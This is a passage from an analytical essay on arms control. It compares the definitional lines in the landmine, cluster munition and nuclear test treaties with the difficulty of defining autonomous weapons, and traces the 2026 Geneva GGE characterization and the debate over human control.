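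Under this definition the same object can change category. A Claymore, a small explosive device that sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it on command and unlawful if a tripwire does. The US Army's Spider system, a set of grenade launchers that an operator fires remotely, originally had a setting that let a victim set it off. The army removed that setting to comply with American policy, although the United States is not a party to the treaty. Parties still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can trigger them. But the definition covers newer designs without amendment, including 3D-printed mines dropped by drones. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that the Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' yearly survey, has found Ukraine using such mines.

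Negotiators of the 2008 cluster munition convention had a harder task. Older cluster bombs scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode act like mines. Several governments wanted to keep newer shells that release a couple of sensor-guided warheads over tanks. The compromise exempts a munition only if it meets five conditions together:

- It has fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
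- Each weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that fails.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions permits the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, which each carry two submunitions of about 6.5 kilograms. The American CBU-105 bomb failed the convention's limits regardless of its reliability, because it carried too many warheads (40) and they were too light. The manufacturer promised that fewer than 1 per cent would remain dangerous. After Saudi-led forces used the bomb in Yemen, researchers found unexploded warheads, and in 2016 the manufacturer announced that it would stop production. The thresholds are still arbitrary at the edges, since adding a tenth submunition to a legal shell with nine would make it illegal, even if all ten were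 perfectly reliable.

The United States did not join the convention but developed a rocket warhead that replaces bomblets with more than 100,000 tungsten fragments. The fragments contain no explosive and so leave no duds, which is what the convention's drafters wanted. Non-parties have also acted against this aim. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and in 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine older shells of a kind that leaves many duds.

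### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to stop underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons from March 1976. The figure was as arbitrary as the five kilotons in the Spratt-Furse law. Because the two governments could negotiate, they did not need a focal point, but they did need a way to measure yields. Engineers could not predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

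Each side estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves. The magnitude *m* of an explosion rises with the logarithm of its yield *Y*, approximately *m* = *a* + 0.75 log *Y*, where *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the magnitude of an identical explosion was perhaps 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would have overestimated the Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 440.

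During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought geology explained the high readings. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance. That summer each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own site. The scientists used a cable, placed in a nearby hole, that the shock wave crushed as it spread. The two governments agreed on new verification terms in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, less than two months after the last Soviet test.

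A numerical limit ended the argument about what was forbidden but left one about measurement. Limits on the computing power used to train AI would raise the same problem.

### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

No party left the Mine Ban Treaty in the quarter-century after it entered into force in 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and, according to UN News (2025), cited the change in their security since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

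Ukraine could not leave this way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced, acquired and used new mines. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian parliamentarian, argued that his country could not stay bound by restrictions that did not bind its enemy. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) reports his argument and the reply of Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher, who fears that other parties in extreme situations will follow the precedent.

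None of these governments claimed that its mines fell outside the definition. In the dispute over armed drones, by contrast, the United States stayed in the INF Treaty and interpreted the word "missile" in its own favour. The clear rule on mines left the border states little room for reinterpretation, so they had to leave publicly and give six months' notice. The rule's clarity made their departures conspicuous but did not prevent them. At least 22 parties expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

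The ban's rigidity may have contributed to these withdrawals. Governments that want mines on their eastern borders can argue that a fenced and mapped minefield harms few civilians, which would make a total ban over-inclusive. Campaigners answer that fighting can move and fences can fall, and that civilians made up at least 84 per cent of those killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025. But most of that harm happened elsewhere, with Myanmar and Syria alone accounting for about half of the 6,929 casualties, so the figure is weak evidence about fenced minefields in Finland. A standard would have let the border states lay some mines and remain parties to the treaty, but it would have given every other party the same freedom.

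The threat did not decide every case, either. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), though it says it has never produced mines and has lived for decades with mines laid by others. The treaty now has 162 parties, including new members Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, down from 166 before the exits. Of the current parties, 157 report that they hold no stocks of mines.

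The ban on possession has also slowed rearmament. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, so they cannot draw on old stockpiles. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and its factories may start production at the end of 2026, according to the Landmine Monitor as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

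The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on countries that never joined has weakened. The United States had hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, but in 2025 it reversed its own limits on them, and the Monitor says it may have scattered air-dropped mines in Iran in March 2026. The evidence from Iran is of anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but the system that delivers them can also carry anti-personnel mines.

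The five governments still have to obey the 1996 protocol. It requires an army to fence and guard its long-lasting anti-personnel mines unless an enemy attack has forced the army to give up control of the area.

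## Why autonomy has no visible first crossing

The Mine Ban Treaty depends on one feature, whether a person's presence sets the mine off. Autonomy offers no such feature because it is a matter of degree. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS told diplomats at the CCW in April 2015 that a central question was "how much autonomy?" (CNAS 2015). Since the Second World War, weapons have gradually taken over more of the work of attacking, in steps that governments did not stop. UN experts reported what looked like a decisive step in 2021, but nobody could establish that it had happened.

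### Three meanings of autonomy

People use the word for at least three different things, according to Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*:

- *The task.* A machine may steer, recognise objects, rank targets or choose the moment to fire.
- *The human role.* A person may be in the loop, on the loop or out of it.
- *The complexity of the machine.* A tripwire works by a mechanical switch, and a programmable thermostat follows rules. A learning system may behave in ways that nobody could predict from its code. Scharre and Horowitz saw no clear boundaries between these.

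A machine's complexity, its degree of human supervision and the task it performs vary independently. A toaster and a land mine are equally simple and equally unsupervised once activated, but they perform different tasks.

| Weapon | What the machine does | Human role | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine with a tripwire | Explodes when someone touches the wire | None after laying | Mechanical switch |
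| Homing torpedo | Steers towards a ship's noise | Crew chooses the ship | Simple sensor |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Finds and shoots at incoming missiles | Crew supervises and can stop it | Radar and fixed rules |
| Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon | Searches for a radar and dives on it | None after launch | Radio sensor and fixed rules |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to a marked target | Pilot chooses the target | Image-tracking software |

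The drone is among the most complex of these five weapons and the mine is the simplest, although only the drone has a person choosing its target. Two governments could therefore agree to ban "highly autonomous" weapons but mean different ones. In 2012 an American defence advisory board abandoned the idea of "levels" of autonomy.

### Small steps since 1943

In 1943 German submarines began to use the Zaunkönig, or Wren, torpedo. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The crew could not call it back, but they had already chosen a ship to attack, and the homing only corrected their aim. Scharre and Horowitz point out that firing it into empty sea would have wasted a torpedo.

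Defensive guns took autonomy further. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Horowitz (2016) classes close-in weapons of this kind as autonomous under human supervision. By 2015 at least 30 states had supervised systems or were developing them. States had good reasons to accept them, since a missile may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, the systems shoot at objects and not at people, and the crew can switch them off by hand. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may not switch them off before the first mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries, which have a similar mode, shot down allied aircraft. Scharre called these shootdowns accidents on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and armies kept the systems.

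The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, chooses its own target without supervision. Users launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it searches until it detects one. The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but it can fly for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to know of a particular radar before firing. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours. By Scharre and Horowitz's definition, it is a fully autonomous weapon, and they say the sensor on such a weapon need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's. Israel sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The United States quarrelled with Israel in 2004 and 2005 over its work on China's Harpys, but it objected to arming China, not to the weapon's autonomy.

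Once a weapon is in common use, it can be cited as an argument against any definition that would include it. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong", because it would miss what was new. They objected that one campaign group's minimum standards for human control, read strictly, would ban weapons going back to the catapult. That is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted rule, but it also means that the longer governments take to agree on a line, the more weapons they will want to permit.

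### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a reason to automate more. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video and often loses the picture just before impact because jamming, trees or buildings interrupt the signal. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone on it if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, as with the Wren. The next small step is to let the software look for a target itself if the marked one has gone or the pilot had no time to mark one.

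Some weapons may already select targets by themselves. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, as widely used in Ukraine and reportedly equipped with AI-based targeting. The paper also lists the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, among the AI-enabled systems that armies have deployed. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia was using a drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself.

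Claims about autonomous weapons describe what a weapon can do, but rarely how it was operated in a particular strike. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones on the front were still mostly remotely controlled.

### What the UN panel reported from Libya

The Kargu-2 attack in Libya is the best-known candidate for a first crossing. On 27 March 2020 the government in Tripoli began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the drones' part in it in two paragraphs of a 548-page report. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous ones needed no data link to attack. These paragraphs leave the main facts open:

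- *Which weapon attacked.* The word "or" allows for piloted drones having made any given attack. Howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing in the offensive.
- *How it chose its target.* A weapon that can attack without a link may still have one, and its operator may have used it.
- *When and where.* The panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack. Its list of arms transfers gives 27 May 2020, two months into the offensive, as the date on which it identified the weapon.
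- *Whether anyone died.* The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but its grammar attaches the phrase to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints for law students, applied it to Haftar's forces.

The panel's annex on the Kargu-2 consists of one infographic. The panel's job was to investigate breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed the drone because Turkey had supplied it. Sending rifles would equally have broken the embargo. The panel recorded violations of the law of war elsewhere in Libya but, as the Lieber Institute observes, did not say whether the use of the Kargu-2 was unlawful.

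The Turkish side denied the central claim. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the denial by the manufacturer, STM. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could field the capability but always kept the final order with people, according to TURDEF's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources confirmed that the Kargu-2 had flown in Libya several times, but said that it only found its own way to the area and that operators then decided on each strike. All of them had an interest in denying the claim, but no independent evidence contradicts them.

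Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher who had drawn attention to the panel's paragraphs, thought they strongly implied autonomous attacks. But George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) quotes him as saying "we don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". For him the open question was whether any operator had chosen to use the autonomous setting against people.

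Better evidence might not have produced agreement either. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said the drone would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon if it could tell targets apart by features such as faces, as its maker claimed. If it only locked onto moving shapes in its video, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. Its actual capability was probably somewhere between the two.

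Headlines called the attack a first, but that also depended on a carefully chosen category. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that, if confirmed, this would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning. Without the machine-learning qualifier, the claim would have had to account for older weapons such as the Harpy. The panel also listed a Harpy on the Tripoli government's side in April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2, but that entry drew little attention.

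The Libya episode therefore could not mark a visible crossing of a line, as a nuclear attack would. No rule prohibited autonomous attacks, and governments did not agree that such an attack had taken place. UNIDIR hoped the episode would inform the CCW's review conference that December, but the conference did not open treaty negotiations.

### One drone, two settings

Kallenborn said in The Verge's article, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." He said autonomy is a matter of programming. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly write that loitering munitions may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that software carries out, depending on the mission. An army can therefore cross the line on one flight and return on the next without building, moving or testing anything.

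The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI systems have no comparable physical signature. UNIDIR doubted that even taking a captured drone apart would always show what it could do. Even if it did, it would not show which setting the operator had chosen, and an attack drone usually destroys itself.

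The Libya panel's work shows how much easier it is to trace hardware. The panel established that the cargo ship *Bana* left Turkey in January 2020, supposedly for Tunisia, and unloaded weapons in Tripoli. Its evidence included crew testimony, photographs of howitzers on board and a receipt for fuel delivered in the port, though Turkey did not answer its enquiries in any detail. Photographs like these would not show a weapon's software setting, which perhaps only the operator knows.

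### The argument from small steps

Philosophers call this kind of problem a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Yet if that were always true, no amount of sand would be a heap. For weapons the argument runs as follows:

1. Armies may use a torpedo that homes in on a ship its crew has chosen.
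2. If armies may use one weapon, they may use another that does only slightly more by itself.
3. Armies may therefore use a weapon that roams a city looking for people to kill.

The anti-radar weapons show how small the steps can be. The Harpy can stay in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM, but 38 models could close that gap if each flew just 10 per cent longer than the one before. No single model would mark the point at which the crew stopped choosing a radar and started choosing an area.

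The argument also works in reverse. If the weapon that roams the city is forbidden, so is one that does slightly less by itself, and eventually so is the torpedo. Since the same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, something must be wrong with the assumption that a small step never matters, but philosophers disagree about what. Timothy Williamson holds that an exact boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Others hold that "this is a heap" becomes gradually truer as the sand piles up. An army can't use either view to work out where its enemy thinks the boundary lies.

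Whatever the right answer to the puzzle, small steps also create a practical problem between enemies. A government retaliates when it sees a clear departure from what went before, as Israel did when Syria shifted its fire from outposts to civilians. If each step differs only slightly from what the government has already tolerated, the government never has an occasion to act. Schelling's child gets from wet feet to swimming out of sight in the same way.

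### Clear cases and conventional lines

One reply is that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. A torpedo fired at a chosen ship is clearly under human direction, and a machine that hunts people through a city for a week is not. A treaty could forbid the clearly autonomous weapons and leave the Kargu-2 for later argument.

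Domestic law often works despite doubtful cases because courts settle them. But between enemies, each government classifies its own weapons, as the United States did when it decided that a Reaper was not a missile. A case of autonomy must also be clear to the people under attack, not just to an engineer with the design documents. If a drone hits a moving truck through heavy jamming, they might suspect autonomy, but a pilot could have marked the truck before the link failed.

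The other reply is that societies draw sharp lines on continuous scales all the time. People are hardly wiser voters on their eighteenth birthday than the day before, and driving at 101 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 100. These lines are arbitrary but still work, because a fixed line stops gradual drift. Suppose two armies could score any weapon's autonomy from 0 to 100, and each objected only when the other raised its level by more than 10 points at once. An army starting at 0 and moving 10 points at a time would reach 100 in ten steps without an objection. If both had agreed on a limit of 40, the fifth step would break it.

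This is a good answer to the sorites paradox, since the line does not have to mark a real difference or need a court. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was just as arbitrary, and the United States and the Soviet Union operated under it for years. But they could roughly estimate each other's yields.

No one has a scale for autonomy that combines the task, the human role and the complexity of the machine into a single number. The things that outsiders can measure are poor substitutes. Flight time separates the HARM from the Harpy, but a Reaper can stay up for more than a day while its pilot chooses every target. An outside investigator could replace the court, as the OPCW's laboratories partly did for tear gas, but would need the drone's software and flight records, which the accused government holds. If the government released them to clear itself, it would help its enemy defeat the weapon,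 and the enemy could still doubt that the drone had been running that software during the flight.

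## How the 2026 Geneva text defines an autonomous weapon

There is no single scale for autonomy, so diplomats at the CCW have tried to define the boundary in words. In September 2026 their expert group, the GGE, agreed on a description of the weapons that a future instrument would cover. Any later rule will depend on this description, because it would not apply to weapons outside it.

### Rival definitions

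The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons since 2012. Its current definition, in a January 2023 directive, uses the standard formula of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by an operator, and expressly includes weapons that the operator supervises and can override. Sari (2026), a law professor at the University of Exeter, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer that approved the targets would not count as one.

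The directive also has a category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines. Its categories determine how much senior review a weapon needs before the Pentagon develops or fields it, but they do not ban any weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American policy allows the development and use of autonomous weapons, and that officials have said competitors might compel the United States to build them.

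The ICRC's definition is almost the same, but it refers to applying force instead of engaging. Once someone activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC makes no exception for mines. It wants governments to ban some of these weapons and restrict the others, so it has a reason to define them broadly.

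China has proposed a much narrower category. In a 2022 paper for the CCW it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills or maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

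If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly any real weapon qualifies. A buried anti-personnel mine arguably has the first four, but it does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target, so China would give up very little by banning this category.

Some governments distrusted definitions. In a 2023 statement, *Characterization of LAWS*, the United Kingdom warned that definitions risked "drawing arbitrary lines" and said the group should describe the weapons' characteristics instead. The group's texts therefore use "characterization", which commits governments to less than a definition would.

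### From the December draft to the adopted report

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a shared draft after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination had to be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. Under this draft, a weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets or if someone could use it without killing anybody. States remained free to change the description later and to exempt certain types of system.

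By June 2026 the draft also excluded weapons that attack only targets people have already selected. In July the chair circulated a draft report with the characterization as paragraph 25, followed by a revised version on 3 September. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he displayed the paragraph on the evening of Friday 4 September and recorded how the group understood it. He then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that keeps a meeting officially on its last day, and delegates adopted the report by consensus early on Saturday. UNODA lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A year earlier, Liu (2025) had thought the group might well fail to agree, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

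The adopted report is not binding. Besides characterizing autonomous weapons, it affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia resisted parts of the draft until late that night, and the United States wanted more flexibility on human judgement.

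Human Rights Watch lists what was removed from the final version. The December draft's rules covered the design and development of weapons as well as their use, and the draft included a call for "due regard for ethical considerations". The final report omits both references, along with any mention of predictability. It also uses IHL alone, not international law as a whole, as the standard for compliance. A restriction that would have limited these weapons to military targets had already been removed by July.

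Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. Human Rights Watch also criticized the text but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Most of the remaining duties restate existing law. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood each "must" in the text to reflect obligations a state already had. This probably made a broad description of autonomous weapons easier to accept, since a government gives up little when the description covers its weapon.

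### Capability or purpose

The December draft covered any weapon that "can" do these things. Paragraph 25 says "is capable of", and delegations argued over whether the definition should instead depend on what a weapon was designed to do or on its primary function. The chair recorded that the group had considered such proposals but not adopted them.

The Kargu-2 drone shows how a test of design differs from a test of capability. Its manufacturer denied that it could strike autonomously. If a captured one proved able to, the company could still argue that it had designed the drone for an operator to order each strike, and under a test of design that argument might exclude the Kargu-2 from the paragraph. A test of capability would include the drone even on flights when a pilot chose every target.

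Ireland's delegate called the "designed to" proposal another loophole, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the final session. The phrases "sole object" in the 1899 gas declaration and "primarily designed" in the 1996 mines protocol support her point, since they left similar loopholes.

Under a capability test, investigators in the Libya case would also not have to know which setting the operator had chosen. They would only have to find out whether the drone had an autonomous setting, though even that can be hard to establish. But the test is over-inclusive, since it covers a gun whose crew has never used its automatic mode.

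### "Identify" beside "select" and "engage"

The American and ICRC definitions have two verbs. The Geneva text has a third, "identify", which the group dropped in May 2025 and restored that December. Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* that delegations at the September 2025 session used the word in two senses. Some meant recognising an object on the battlefield that matched a stored profile, while others seemed to mean developing the profile.

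If "identify" meant developing the target profile, the text would cover almost nothing. The Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with a library that people have loaded into it, so it would not identify its own targets. The ICRC warned that the text would then exclude many autonomous weapons. Delegates tried adding a definition of "identify", but France thought this would fail, as the attempt to define "lethality" had.

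In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argued for returning to two verbs, with "select" understood to include identification. Before a launch, people decide which types of target to attack, build the profiles and set how close a match must be, and the weapon does the rest of the identification. Because identification is always shared in this way, a government could point to the human share and claim that the weapon did not identify targets by itself.

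The group kept all three verbs, but the chair's recorded understanding removes most of the danger. Under that understanding, a weapon still meets the characterization if people set only a category of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it.

### "Lethal"

China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the definition because it is part of the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others saw no need for it. The law of war does not distinguish weapons by whether they kill, and whether a weapon kills anyone depends partly on how an army uses it.

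The compromise keeps the word "lethal" in the name and adds subparagraph (b), under which a weapon still meets the definition even if it can be used without killing anyone. In the final session, South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the main sentence. Ireland objected that this would undermine the compromise. New Zealand worried that it would narrow the text too far, and said any such addition would have to refer to what the weapon could do rather than the result of each use. The chair later recorded that the manner of engagement is also judged by what the weapon can do.

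On that reading, a Harpy counts even if it destroys a radar with nobody near it. The word may still exclude a machine that could not kill, such as a drone that catches other drones in a net.

### Targets that personnel have chosen

The longest dispute in the final session was over two sentences in subparagraph (a). One includes a weapon in the characterization even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but nothing more specific. The other excludes weapons that attack a specific target or group of targets that people have determined. The exclusion resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. Without it, the text might have covered many ordinary guided missiles.

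Suppose an officer launches a munition at five tanks beside a farm. If the exclusion covers a "group of specific targets", he must have chosen each tank. If it covers a "specific group of targets", he may have chosen only the formation, and the software might then attack a sixth vehicle that joins it before the munition arrives. The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate argued that the other wording could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category. South Korea thought that moving "specific" would make the word redundant.

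The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained that it means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class such as "tanks" does not qualify if the system decides which tanks to attack. This explanation answers the broader part of Bangladesh's objection, but not the question of the sixth vehicle.

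Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland also objected to the exclusion because an operator's knowledge of a target goes out of date as a weapon stays in the air or travels farther. After several hours, the specific group of tanks an officer chose may have left, and a tractor may be standing in its place. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported the proposal, but the understanding that the chair recorded contains no limit on time or distance. The exclusion is also hard for an enemy to check, because it depends on what the attackers decided before the launch.

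### Five weapons under the text

| Weapon | Paragraph 25, as the chair explained it | US directive | China's "unacceptable" category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Doubtful | Not covered | Outside |
| Phalanx, the ship's defensive gun | Inside | Autonomous, under supervision | Outside |
| Missile that locks on after launch | Outside if the crew chose the target | Semi-autonomous if the crew chose the target | Outside |
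| Loitering munition given a class of targets | Inside | Autonomous | Outside |
| Drone whose operator approves each strike | Outside, unless it can also strike without approval | Not autonomous, unless it can also strike without approval | Outside |

Landmines are the hardest case for the definition. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts them among weapons with autonomous functions, but a pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a cow, so it is a stretch to say that it identifies anything. A lawyer could argue that it identifies whatever is heavy enough to trigger it. The answer matters little because mines have their own protocol and treaty. A more advanced mine that recognises a tank by its sound and fires a warhead at it fits the definition much better.

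Phalanx meets the definition because it has an automatic mode, and the crew's ability to switch that mode off does not change what the gun can do. The exclusion for chosen targets does not apply, because the crew has chosen to defend against missiles in general. It also makes no difference that the gun is meant to hit objects. But the text would not ban Phalanx just for meeting the definition. Several delegations defended a broad characterization by arguing that the prohibitions would come separately.

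A missile that locks on after launch may or may not meet the definition, depending on how it is used. If a crew knows of a particular tank behind a hill and fires at it, leaving the seeker to find it in flight, the exclusion applies. If the crew fires into a valley to hit whatever tank the seeker finds, the missile has selected the target. This is in tension with the chair's explanation that the characterization depended on what a system could do, because the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A government could argue that its missile never meets the definition because crews always choose the target, and its critics could reply that the missile is capable of selecting targets itself.

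The Harpy is a clear example of a munition with a target class. The Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that Sari discusses, is a less clear case. It can learn what a type of target looks like and match that to what its camera sees, and its users decide beforehand whether it may attack a secondary target. The paragraph would not cover the bomb if it were aimed at one chosen target, but probably does if the bomb may go on to pick its own secondary target.

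A drone whose operator approves each strike falls outside the definition only if its software cannot attack without that approval. A drone with terminal guidance like that on Ukrainian drones also falls outside, because the pilot marked the target. But the definition covers the drone if the same software can pick another vehicle when it loses the marked one.

### The Review Conference and the mandate to 2028

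Campaigners wanted the CCW's review conference in November to turn this text into a treaty quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters.

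The dispute was partly over the verb "negotiate". Some delegations refused to accept it, the conference's Swiss president told reporters, so the mandate that states agreed early on 21 November refers to developing or elaborating an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* took this account from the Swiss broadcaster RTS. This wording does not rule out a treaty. A UN committee with a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding one in 2024. But that mandate called for a convention from the start, while the Geneva mandate does not specify the kind of instrument.

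The group can recommend a binding protocol in 2028, or something weaker such as a political declaration. It must also decide what the instrument will forbid. The president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. Paragraph 25 is also provisional, because its last subparagraph allows for future understandings. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, which was limited to "a set of elements of an instrument".

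Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

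By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on a treaty, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). They cannot outvote the others in Geneva, and Türkiye said at the final session that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those treaties.

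## Human control as a legal requirement

A weapon that meets the Geneva definition is not forbidden. The 2026 report's main condition is that people exercise control and judgement over it so that they can obey the law. Almost every government accepts some version of this condition, but they have argued over the wording for more than a decade because each version would let armies do different things.

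Suppose an officer launches a munition that will search a valley for up to two hours and strike the first tank it finds. He cannot call it back because it has no data link. Whether this weapon is under human control depends on which formula a lawyer applies.

### Four formulas

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed *meaningful human control* in 2013, and campaigners still prefer it. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without such control. Campaigners differ over what it requires. Human Rights Watch told an online consultation in May 2025 that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before, because someone has to weigh the harm to civilians in conditions that change quickly (Varella, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, 2025). The officer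 would fail this test. Stop Killer Robots accepts that control need not be constant or direct, so it might approve the launch if the valley were small and empty enough.

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase *appropriate levels of human judgment*, which does not mention control or specify a level of judgment. An officer could therefore exercise all of that judgment before launch, by checking that enemy tanks were in the target area and that civilians had left.

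The Geneva group's 2025 rolling text used the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. Britain defined judgement as the decision about where, when and how to use the weapon, and control as the means of keeping its effects within that decision. A launch might be acceptable in a desert but not beside a village. Ireland similarly said that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city.

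In September 2026 the group settled on the wording *control and human judgement*. "Human" now describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a timer that switches off the munition after two hours counts as control.

### How the words changed places

In May 2025 Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC supported the "context-appropriate" formula, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called it subjective and said it had no basis in international law. The United States objected to joining judgement and control in a single standard that every state would interpret differently.

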